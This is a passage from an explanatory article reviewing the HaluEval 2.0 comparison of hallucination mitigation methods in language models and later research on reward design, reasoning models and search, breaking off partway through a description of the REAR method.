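# Junyi Li's comparison of hallucination mitigation methods in HaluEval 2.0

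## What the study compared and how it measured hallucination

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its text is nearly always fluent, even when it is wrong, and researchers call these fluent mistakes hallucinations. A *factuality hallucination* is a plausible-sounding statement that conflicts with facts about the world, such as a wrong release date for a phone. Developers have tried many remedies, and most earlier studies tested one at a time. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five on a single benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, which they built for the purpose.

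Junyi Li, who was affiliated with Renmin University of China and the Université de Montréal, led the project. Li designed the method for detecting hallucinations and the two rates that measure them, outlined every experiment, and hired the human labelers. Three other students did much of the remaining work. Jie Chen wrote the code for the detector and the decoding methods, Ruiyang Ren designed and ran the retrieval experiments, and Xiaoxue Cheng handled self-reflexion and prompts. The team posted a preprint in January 2024 and published the paper that August at ACL, a major conference on computational linguistics. The rates below come from the preprint's tables.

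The five methods act at different points. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Retrieval augmentation gives the model documents from a search before it answers. In self-reflexion (the paper's spelling), the model checks and corrects its own answer. Advanced decoding changes the rule for picking each next token. Here it mixed greedy search, which always takes the most probable token, with top-p sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Prompt improvement rewords or extends the instructions, for instance by asking the model to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought, or CoT).

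The team tested the five methods on different sets of models. It tested RLHF on Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models with 7 billion parameters each. It tested self-reflexion on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and the new decoding rules on only the smallest of those. It tested retrieval on five models and prompts on two, with ChatGPT in both groups. Llama 2-Chat 7B comes closest to a shared basis for comparison, since it appears in every test except RLHF.

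Developers have long since replaced all of these models, but newer ones still hallucinate. HalluHard, a newer benchmark, tests models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The best setup was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, though that model is no longer the newest. It hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search and about 60% without it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

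### The questions

HaluEval 2.0 contains 8,770 questions drawn from six existing datasets. They cover biomedicine (1,535), finance (1,125), science (1,409), education (1,701) and "open domain" (3,000), which here means facts from Wikipedia. Experts wrote the biomedical and scientific questions, while those in finance and education are more open-ended. The science dataset consisted of claims, which the team turned into questions using a template.

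Li and colleagues then had ChatGPT answer every question three times and compared the answers using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They kept a question only if the average similarity fell below a threshold, on the assumption that a model tends to give more consistent answers when it has learned the relevant facts than when it is hallucinating.

This heuristic for selecting questions is reasonable but has some side effects. It excludes a question if ChatGPT gives the same wrong answer all three times, and it can keep an open-ended question simply because the question has many good answers. The team also warns that hallucination rates on the selected questions may be far higher than in ordinary use.

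### The GPT-4 detector

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each response in two steps. First it listed the factual statements, meaning those that can be shown to be true or false. Then it received the whole list at once and marked each statement true, false or unknown. Li and colleagues noticed that one statement often supplies the background or conditions for another, so judging them separately, as earlier detectors had, can lead to errors.

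The study counts only statements marked *false* as hallucinations, a rule the team chose to keep the verdicts confident. The count can therefore miss statements that nobody can verify, even though the team lists these as one of six types of factuality hallucination, along with wrong entities, wrong relations, incomplete answers, outdated facts and overclaims. One of the team's examples of an unverifiable statement is a book title on a reading list that matches no book they could find. If GPT-4 marks such a title *unknown*, the study doesn't count it as a hallucination.

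To check the detector, the team picked 1,000 questions, about 200 per domain, and later tested all the mitigation methods on the same questions. ChatGPT answered each question, two people labeled the statements in the answer, and a third person checked the labels. GPT-4's agreement with the human labels ranged from 91.5% in education to 94.7% in finance.

This agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, because false statements are rare. In science, GPT-4 marked an average of 6.4% of the statements in each ChatGPT answer as false on the test subset. If the labelers found a similar share, and if agreement was measured per statement, which the paper doesn't specify, a judge that marked every statement true would have agreed with the labelers about 94% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4. The paper doesn't report how many false statements GPT-4 caught or how many true ones it flagged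 by mistake, and both numbers are needed to tell how good the detector is. The check also covered only ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which GPT-4 judged without using search.

### Two hallucination rates

From the verdicts Li and colleagues computed two rates for each domain. The *macro hallucination rate* (MaHR) is the share of responses that contain at least one false statement. The *micro hallucination rate* (MiHR) is the share of false statements within each response, averaged over responses. With n responses:

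$$\text{MaHR} = \frac{\text{responses with at least one false statement}}{n}$$

$$\text{MiHR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{false statements in response } i}{\text{all statements in response } i}$$

Suppose 1 of 10 statements is false in one response, 1 of 2 in a second and 0 of 5 in a third. MaHR is 66.7%, because two of the three responses contain a false statement. MiHR is 20%, the average of the shares of false statements in each response (10%, 50% and 0%).

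MiHR and MaHR can diverge when answers change length. If each statement a model makes has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the rest, MiHR will be about 10% at any answer length. MaHR will be 1 − 0.9^k for answers of k statements, which is 65% at ten statements, 41% at five and 19% at two. A method that only shortens answers can therefore cut MaHR substantially without making the model more accurate. Shortening can also raise MiHR while leaving MaHR unchanged, because an answer cut from ten statements to five that keeps its one false statement has double the share of false statements.

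In the full benchmark, MaHR and MiHR sometimes rank models differently. In biomedicine, Alpaca 7B does better than Llama 2-Chat 7B on MaHR (53.5% against 58.7%) but worse on MiHR (24.4% against 20.4%). Li and colleagues attribute such cases to some models' shorter answers, which contain fewer facts and so are less informative.

A refusal, such as "I don't know", is the extreme case of a short answer because it contains no factual statement for GPT-4 to mark false. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused so often in the open domain that the team put an asterisk on its MaHR of 39.2%. Without that caveat, it would look better than ChatGPT, which had a MaHR of 47.2%.

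How the study counted refusals is unclear. The formula for MaHR divides by all n responses, so a refusal counts as an answer with no hallucinations. But the published rates do not fit a fixed n. ChatGPT's MaHR in biomedicine on the test subset is 48.75%, and among totals below 250 only 80, 160 and 240 can produce that figure. Llama 2-Chat 7B's rate on the same questions, 69.12%, fits none of those totals. The number of scored responses therefore apparently changed from run to run, perhaps because the team dropped answers without facts. In that case, each model's rate covers only the questions it answered, which may well be the easier ones.

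Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, that HaluEval 2.0 does not measure refusal. In one of their own tests, which used short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 48% of the answers it gave and GPT-4o in 45%, so the two look nearly equal by that rate alone. But Llama refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama got 9% of all questions right and GPT-4o 53%. Dividing the wrong answers by all the questions, including refusals, would make Llama look far safer, at 8% against 43%. A newer benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026), excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates.

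Bang and colleagues also dispute the use of the word "hallucination". They define it as output that departs from the model's training data or from the text it was given, whether or not the output is true. If a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination by their definition. HaluEval 2.0 counts outdated facts as hallucinations, so Bang and colleagues class it as mainly a test of factuality. For anyone who wants models to state fewer falsehoods, this is mostly a question of labels, but it affects the choice of remedy because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which adds nothing to its knowledge.

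Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences for *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and found that most measure a single error rate without separating kinds of error. They would instead divide confident errors into two kinds by rewording the question. If the model answers any rewording correctly, it had the knowledge and misapplied it. Otherwise, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. In their tests, seven mitigation methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors they caught where the model had the knowledge, but about 4% where it seemed to lack it.

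MaHR and MiHR cannot distinguish these two kinds of error. The question filter may even leave a larger share of the fixable kind, because it discards questions that ChatGPT gets wrong in the same way every time. That would make the mitigation methods look slightly more effective than they are. This is only a guess, and checking it would require asking the models every question again in several wordings.

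### The test subset and its margin of error

All mitigation results come from the 1,000-question test subset, where hallucination rates are mostly higher than on the full benchmark. The table gives MaHR in percent for two models. Its last row, the five-domain mean, is the plain average of the five rates above it.

| Domain | ChatGPT, full benchmark | ChatGPT, test subset | Llama 2-Chat 7B, full benchmark | Llama 2-Chat 7B, test subset |
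|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 14.66 | 48.75 | 58.71 | 69.12 |
| Finance | 25.34 | 46.84 | 56.09 | 69.41 |
| Science | 18.27 | 24.14 | 43.58 | 49.25 |
| Education | 33.13 | 53.44 | 66.04 | 71.52 |
| Open domain | 47.19 | 59.77 | 80.99 | 77.35 |
| Five-domain mean | 27.72 | 46.59 | 61.08 | 67.33 |

Li and colleagues selected the subset using the similarity scores from the original filter, but they don't say exactly how. ChatGPT's mean hallucination rate is 19 points higher on the subset, while Llama's is only 6 points higher, as one would expect if Li and colleagues favored the questions on which ChatGPT's answers disagreed most. Whatever the reason, a rate from one set can't serve as a baseline for a rate from the other. The problem is clearest for ChatGPT in biomedicine, where the rate is 14.66% on the full benchmark and 48.75% on the subset. Someone who compared a mitigation result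 from the subset with the full-benchmark rate could mistake a large improvement for a large increase in hallucination.

None of the tables has error bars, so readers have to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. The standard error of a rate p over n responses is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 points for a rate of 50% over 200 responses. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 5 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which is roughly 10 points in a single domain. Averaging over five domains divides this threshold by √5, to about 4.4 points.

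This applies to MaHR. For MiHR, the same reasoning gives only an upper limit on the margin, because the margin depends on how much the share of false statements varies between responses. At a MiHR of 14%, close to ChatGPT's in biomedicine, the limit is about 7 points in a single domain.

These margins are probably too wide. The runs with and without a given method used the same questions, and a question that makes a model hallucinate in one run will tend to do so in the other, so some of the random variation cancels out. Calculating how much would require the results for each question rather than the domain totals. A 3-point drop in one domain could be a small real effect or chance.

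## Training with feedback: RLHF and Li's later findings on reinforcement learning

RLHF usually starts with people who compare a model's answers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 took their place. The team began with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, neither of which had gone through RLHF, and with the 7,770 benchmark questions outside the test subset. They followed a procedure that OpenAI had described:

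1. The untuned model answered a question.
2. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in the answer. If it found any, it rewrote the answer, for up to five rounds, until it found none.
3. The team trained a reward model on the resulting pairs of original and corrected answers.
4. The algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) tuned the model. PPO makes the tokens in answers with better-than-expected scores more likely, while limiting how far each update can shift the model.

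The reward model started from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the model it would score, so that both would start with the same knowledge. Otherwise the reward model might favor facts that the other model had never learned, and that model could earn the reward only by guessing. This only partly solves the problem, because GPT-4 wrote the corrected answers and has learned many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model hasn't. A small reward model often lacks the knowledge to recognize why a correction is right, and it may learn to favor something easier to detect, such as brevity or caution. Li and colleagues did notice that the tuned models wrote more concisely.

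GPT-4 also judged the results. Training doesn't penalize errors that GPT-4 misses, and the test doesn't count them, so the measured gain is probably larger than a human checker would find. The test questions came from the same six datasets as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of questions.

### What RLHF changed

The table gives MaHR in percent on the test subset.

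| Domain | Alpaca 7B | Alpaca 7B with RLHF | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.56 | 67.02 | 72.59 | 70.85 |
| Finance | 73.40 | 70.06 | 73.06 | 70.33 |
| Science | 47.95 | 47.00 | 49.49 | 48.50 |
| Education | 78.84 | 63.95 | 70.78 | 68.32 |
| Open domain | 65.34 | 55.29 | 64.52 | 53.75 |
| Five-domain mean | 68.22 | 60.66 | 66.09 | 62.35 |

Hallucination rates fell in all ten domain results after RLHF. Alpaca's mean fell by 7.6 points, well beyond the 4.4-point margin for chance. Vicuna's fell by 3.7 points, just within that margin, though the margin is probably too wide. Giving Vicuna search results lowered its mean far more, to 50.2%.

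Some of Alpaca's gain may come from shorter answers, which tend to lower MaHR more than MiHR. In relative terms, its mean MaHR fell by 11%, but its mean MiHR fell by only 7% (from 26.2% to 24.4%). Vicuna's MiHR fell by 8% (from 25.0% to 22.9%) and its MaHR by 6%, so its smaller gain seems more likely to reflect better accuracy.

Li and colleagues write that RLHF helped most in biomedicine and the open domain and only mildly in science. This holds for science and the open domain, but in biomedicine Vicuna improved by less than 2 points, its second-smallest gain. Their summary also omits education, where Alpaca made by far its largest gain.

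The team suggests extending RLHF to more domains, since earlier work had concentrated on open-ended ones. But their training set already included about 1,200 science questions. The number of usable pairs may matter more than the subject, because an answer without errors produced no pair. At Alpaca's full-benchmark hallucination rates, science and finance would each have supplied about 500 pairs, biomedicine 700, education 1,000 and the open domain 1,800. Alpaca improved least in science and finance, and Vicuna improved substantially only in the open domain. This explanation is a guess based on domain totals, but it would be easy to test by training on equal numbers of pairs from each domain.

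RLHF did worse in a later comparison. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on four sets of factual questions. Without search, the average share of wrong answers rose with RLHF from 53.1 to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.4 to 62.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. This makes it hard to treat RLHF as a dependable remedy, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the models and questions differed from those of 2024 and the RLHF recipe may have differed too.

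### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of their training uses a simpler reward than RLHF does, in which a program checks whether the final answer, often to a math problem, is correct. Junyi Li, by then at the National University of Singapore, studied the side effects of this training with Hwee Tou Ng. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six ordinary models with six reasoning counterparts and concluded that reasoning training sharply increases hallucination.

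Li and Ng used three tests. In TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart, HalluQA, a model answers questions and another model judges whether the answers are truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks which of two candidate answers to a question is correct. The table shows some of the scores in percent, where higher is better. The last row shows FSPO, their proposed remedy.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
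|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. But OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three, which doesn't fit the general claim. And four of the six reasoning models in the main comparison were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1. They had no reinforcement learning of their own, so their scores are weak evidence of its effects.

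The HaluEval-QA scores are also hard to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, too far below the 50% expected from random guessing for ignorance alone to explain. Many of its outputs probably broke off early or gave the answer in the wrong form, and Li and Ng list both among the causes of error they found. The test also measures whether a model can recognize a false answer, which is a different skill from not producing one.

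Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, got a different result for the same DeepSeek pair. They used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which ask for short facts from memory. R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 23.8% and 76.8% for V3. All four models that had supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Models with only one of these stages mostly got worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination.

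Higher accuracy, however, can come with more hallucination, because a model that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" will get more questions right and also more wrong. Wei and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward only for correct answers. Without search, its average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. R1 could therefore answer more questions correctly than V3 and still state more falsehoods, so both papers could be right about the two models.

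A model's accuracy can also fall without it giving more false answers. In one failure that Yao and colleagues describe, a model repeats the same flawed thought until it runs out of space.

Neither paper isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models in each pair also differ in training data and other respects. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources, including both papers, for a controlled comparison in which one change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. They found none, but they stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

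### Li and Ng's explanation and remedy

Li and Ng trace the problem to rewards that depend only on the final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They propose three causes:

- **Unstable updates.** If a model answers correctly with probability p, most attempts teach it nothing when p is small, and the rare success causes a large jump.
- **Pressure to explore.** To find the rare correct answer, the model has to keep trying varied outputs, and many of these will be fabrications.
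- **Confident errors.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets a reward of zero. It never stumbles on the right answer, so nothing pushes it to change.

The paper states the point about instability too loosely. It gives the variance of an update as proportional to p(1 − p) and calls this extremely high for small p, but p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p does. The variation relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p), grows as p shrinks, from 1 at p = 0.5 to about 10 at p = 0.01. The claim in the paper's proof is about this relative variation.

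A larger gap is that the three causes mostly explain why training might fail to remove errors. To account for the comparison of R1 with V3, they would have to show that a model will end up with more errors than it started with, and they don't. They also don't apply directly to distilled models, which learned without a reward.

Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), also rewards the reasoning. A separate model compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For an answer with N sentences of reasoning, z₁ to z_N, the reward is

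$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

A correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted gets a reward of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. A wrong answer with four supported sentences still gets 1, so the model receives a useful signal even when it answers incorrectly.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

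$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely when their advantage A is positive and less likely when it is negative. FSPO reverses the sign of A for contradicted sentences in above-average answers and for supported sentences in below-average ones. The model therefore doesn't learn a false step just because the final answer was right.

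Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 math problems. The model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the math test MATH-500. FSPO also beat plain GRPO on both tests, which is better evidence that the step scores help than the improvement over the untrained model.

The 35-point gain on HaluEval-QA probably overstates the effect on hallucination. The untrained model scored at chance, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow the test's format. Some of the training questions also came from HotpotQA, the dataset used to build HaluEval-QA. The gains on TruthfulQA (20 points) and HalluQA (12.5 points) are smaller but more convincing.

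An outside test of FSPO was less encouraging. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used FSPO as a baseline for its own method on three small reasoning models. It measured the share of answers that stuck to a supplied text, which can differ from the share that are true. FSPO raised this share from 66.2% to 69.5% on one model and by less than half a percentage point on the other two.

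Other experiments by Nie and colleagues support Li and Ng's reasons for scoring each step. When they rewarded only correct answers, one model's final answers became more faithful to the text while its reasoning became less so. They also collected unsupported reasoning steps that happened to precede correct answers, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. Two models gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of these questions. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers kept the most damaging of five questions in each case, but they show that a bad step can do harm even when the answer that follows it is right.

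### Rewards for facts and for admitting ignorance

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of rewarding factual accuracy in *KnowRL*, giving credit for reasoning that Wikipedia supports. A distilled 7B model improved from 33.1% to 38.2% on TruthfulQA, but supervised fine-tuning alone reached 37.1%, so the reinforcement learning added little.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a much stricter rule, giving an answer a reward of 1 only if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors, and 0 otherwise. In long answers, this cut hallucination rates by 39.3% without hurting math, coding or the ability to follow instructions. Rewards that gave partial credit also improved factuality but lowered quality. The all-or-nothing rule is close to what MaHR measures, and the checker uses documents, whereas the 2024 experiment relied on GPT-4's memory.

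The largest reductions come from scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer during training. Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Without search, Llama 3.1 8B's average share of wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell only from 32.1 to 31.0%. It declined to answer about 48% of the questions, up from 15%, and would have answered most of the additional ones wrongly. Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy, falling from 22.7 to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9%. It declined more than two thirds of the questions.

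This reward can make training collapse. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and saying "I don't know" twice. The average reward is −0.75, and "I don't know" scores above it, so GRPO makes that response more likely. If enough questions are that hard, the model may start to decline everything. Its rewards are then all equal, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. *KARL* (2026) documents this collapse.

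Adjusting the reward for "I don't know" may help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer wrong answers. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the reward during training according to the model's confidence, which they estimate from its repeated attempts at a question. Their method preserved accuracy and had a modest advantage over a fixed reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets.

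Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that RLHF can reduce hallucination but that the effect depends on the domain. The later experiments suggest that it depends at least as much on how the reward scores different kinds of answers. Using the same starting model and the same questions, Wei and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers by 10 points when "I don't know" scored the same as an error, and lowered it by 33 points when "I don't know" scored better. The 2024 experiment had no explicit reward for declining to answer, so its modest gains don't show the limit of what training with feedback can do.

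## Giving the model search results: retrieval augmentation

RLHF can change how a model uses its knowledge, but it is a poor way to supply facts the model never learned. Retrieval augmentation can supply them directly.

Li and colleagues sent each question word for word to Bing and gave the models only the snippets, the short extracts shown with each link on a results page. Searching with the unedited questions may have hurt the results in science, where the team's template had added phrases such as "Can you provide some explanations to this statement?" to the questions.

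### The number and relevance of snippets

The team first gave ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 search snippets. Both models usually hallucinated least with two snippets, although ChatGPT did best with five on science questions. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results with more snippets to largely irrelevant text in the lower-ranked ones.

This test can't separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of a longer prompt, but a second test separates them better. The team gave the model one snippet drawn at random from Bing's top k results, so the snippet's average rank fell from first at k = 1 to 5.5 at k = 10. Less relevant snippets led to more hallucination, though less so for ChatGPT than for Llama 2-Chat. Relevance here means Bing's ranking, since nobody rated the snippets themselves.

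Li and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's steadiness to its greater ability. ChatGPT may instead have relied less on the snippets because it could answer more of the questions from memory. If so, the snippets would affect its answers less, whether they were good or bad.

### What retrieval changed

For the main comparison, all five models received the top two snippets. The table gives hallucination rates in percent on the test subset, first without retrieval and then with it. Every row except the last shows MaHR, the share of answers with at least one false statement. The last row shows MiHR, the average share of false statements per answer.

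| Domain | ChatGPT | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 48.75 → 23.98 | 69.12 → 45.13 | 70.56 → 43.62 | 72.59 → 43.24 | 71.36 → 43.20 |
| Finance | 46.84 → 38.85 | 69.41 → 63.92 | 69.95 → 64.74 | 73.06 → 61.41 | 67.86 → 55.87 |
| Science | 24.14 → 21.15 | 49.25 → 34.81 | 42.21 → 32.65 | 49.49 → 34.75 | 47.45 → 32.79 |
| Education | 53.44 → 35.97 | 71.52 → 62.84 | 69.14 → 62.59 | 70.78 → 60.28 | 68.07 → 60.94 |
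| Open domain | 59.77 → 34.15 | 77.35 → 55.81 | 76.34 → 47.62 | 64.52 → 51.15 | 74.31 → 52.27 |
| Five-domain mean, MaHR | 46.59 → 30.82 | 67.33 → 52.50 | 65.64 → 50.24 | 66.09 → 50.17 | 65.81 → 49.01 |
| Five-domain mean, MiHR | 13.82 → 13.13 | 25.24 → 19.08 | 24.54 → 18.35 | 24.95 → 17.51 | 24.90 → 17.53 |

With retrieval, MaHR fell in all 25 combinations of model and domain. Each model's mean across the five domains fell by 15 to 17 points, more than three times the 4.4-point margin for chance. Li and colleagues chose to use two search snippets after testing different numbers on ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B, which may slightly inflate the improvement for those two models. But the other three models, which were not used to make that choice, improved just as much.

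The gains varied widely by domain. Averaged over the five models, MaHR fell by 27 points in biomedicine and 22 in the open domain, but only by 11 in science, 10 in education and 8 in finance. The smallest gain was in finance for both Llama 2-Chat models, in education for both Vicuna models, and in science for ChatGPT, whose rate there was already low.

The kind of question probably explains much of this. A single snippet can answer many of the open-domain questions, but one finance question asks about US record retention requirements for individuals. A full answer to that includes many separate claims about documents, deadlines and exceptions, and two snippets will cover only a few of them.

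### Did smaller models gain more?

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps smaller models more, because they have less knowledge and more errors to correct. Mean MiHR supports this, falling by 6.2 points for Llama 2-Chat 7B and by only 0.7 for ChatGPT. But mean MaHR fell slightly more for ChatGPT (15.8 points) than for Llama (14.8), and the relative drop was clearly larger for ChatGPT (34% against 22%).

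Within a model family, size made almost no difference to how much retrieval helped. Mean MiHR fell by 6.2 points for both sizes of Llama 2-Chat and by 7.4 points for both sizes of Vicuna. The contrast is between ChatGPT and the four open models, which differ from it in much more than size.

Oddly, ChatGPT's MaHR fell by a third while its MiHR barely moved. Dividing MiHR by MaHR helps explain this. Answers with no false statements add zero to both rates, so the ratio is the average share of false statements in the answers that have at least one. In biomedicine this share rose from 29% to 51% for ChatGPT, while for Llama 2-Chat 7B it fell from 39% to 33%. So ChatGPT gave flawed answers half as often, but a larger part of each flawed answer was wrong on average.

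Shorter answers would produce this pattern. Suppose each of ChatGPT's statements independently has a 13.8% chance of being false. Answers of about four statements would then give a MaHR close to the 46.6% measured without retrieval, and answers of two and a half statements would give 31%, almost exactly the rate measured with retrieval. ChatGPT's gain could therefore come almost entirely from shorter answers. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so this is only a guess, but it makes ChatGPT's lower MaHR weak evidence of better accuracy. The open models' results are more convincing because both of their rates fell.

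In finance, ChatGPT's MiHR rose from 13.55% to 15.25% with retrieval. This was the only one of the 50 domain results that got worse, and a change this small could easily be due to chance.

### A judge without search

The scoring may also have distorted the results, because GPT-4 judged the statements using only what it had learned in training, without the snippets. For example, if a snippet names a chief executive appointed after GPT-4's training data ended, and a model repeats the name correctly, GPT-4 may mark the statement false because its training data names the predecessor. This would make retrieval look worse than it is. But if a model repeats a snippet's mistake about something obscure, GPT-4 may mark the statement *unknown* instead of false, which would make retrieval look better than it is.

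This is an inference, and we can't tell from the paper which error was more common, because the human check didn't cover answers written with retrieval. Rules and prices change often in finance, so errors of the first kind may have contributed to ChatGPT's higher MiHR there.

Later work supports the general worry. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models whether each text contained one. Without search, GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4, scored 71.3% on the English texts, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding web results helped five Qwen3 models find and correct the errors. Planted errors may be harder to spot than a model's own, so these scores don't show how often GPT-4 was wrong in 2024.

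In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that reads only search snippets may reject a true claim because the supporting passage lies deeper in the page. Their own judge, which opens the pages, agreed with human labelers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for an older judge that reads snippets. The comparison covered only about 120 claims, so the gap amounts to about seven claims.

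### What newer models gain from search

Newer models can usually write their own queries and open the pages they find, and their gains from search range from none to very large. Fan and colleagues required models to cite sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For code, they counted responses that used nonexistent packages or functions. The table shows the models' hallucination rates in percent, without and then with web search.

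| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

As in 2024, results differed widely between domains, which the average doesn't show. The two small increases could be due to chance. Search reduced invented references much more than it reduced misreporting of sources. On the research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its cited sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

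OpenAI's own tests also show a benefit from browsing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a family of models that OpenAI tested on FActScore, a benchmark that checks the facts in biographies. Without browsing, seven models had hallucination rates between 3.7% and 37.7%. With browsing, five of them had rates between 1.0% and 5.7%.

But search may add little on everyday questions. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took factual questions from real chatbot conversations and had an automatic fact-checker score the answers from 0 to 1. With search, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.890 to 0.896 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 0.867 to 0.916. Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, and Ceron and colleagues suggest small models might benefit more from search, but they call this speculation because the companies don't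 disclose the models' sizes.

The opposite extreme is a question about something that changed after the model was trained. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including football transfers and new drug warnings. Search raised the models' accuracy in checking claims about them by 27 to 42 points. The two studies' results are compatible, because search helps most when a model's knowledge is missing or out of date, and many everyday questions don't fall into that category. This also suggests refining the 2024 claim about small models, since the benefit of search depends on whether the model already knows the answer, and size is only a rough guide to that.

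### Irrelevant documents and REAR

Some of the same researchers went on to tackle the noise problem. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *REAR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to judge how relevant a document is before using it. Ruiyang Ren was one of the two lead authors, and Junyi Li was the third author. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the question q with one document d, and a small added layer turns its internal representation of the pair into a relevance score s.
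2. The model receives the score as an extra input and writes an answer a. Training teaches it to rely on the document if the score is high and on its own memory if the score is low.
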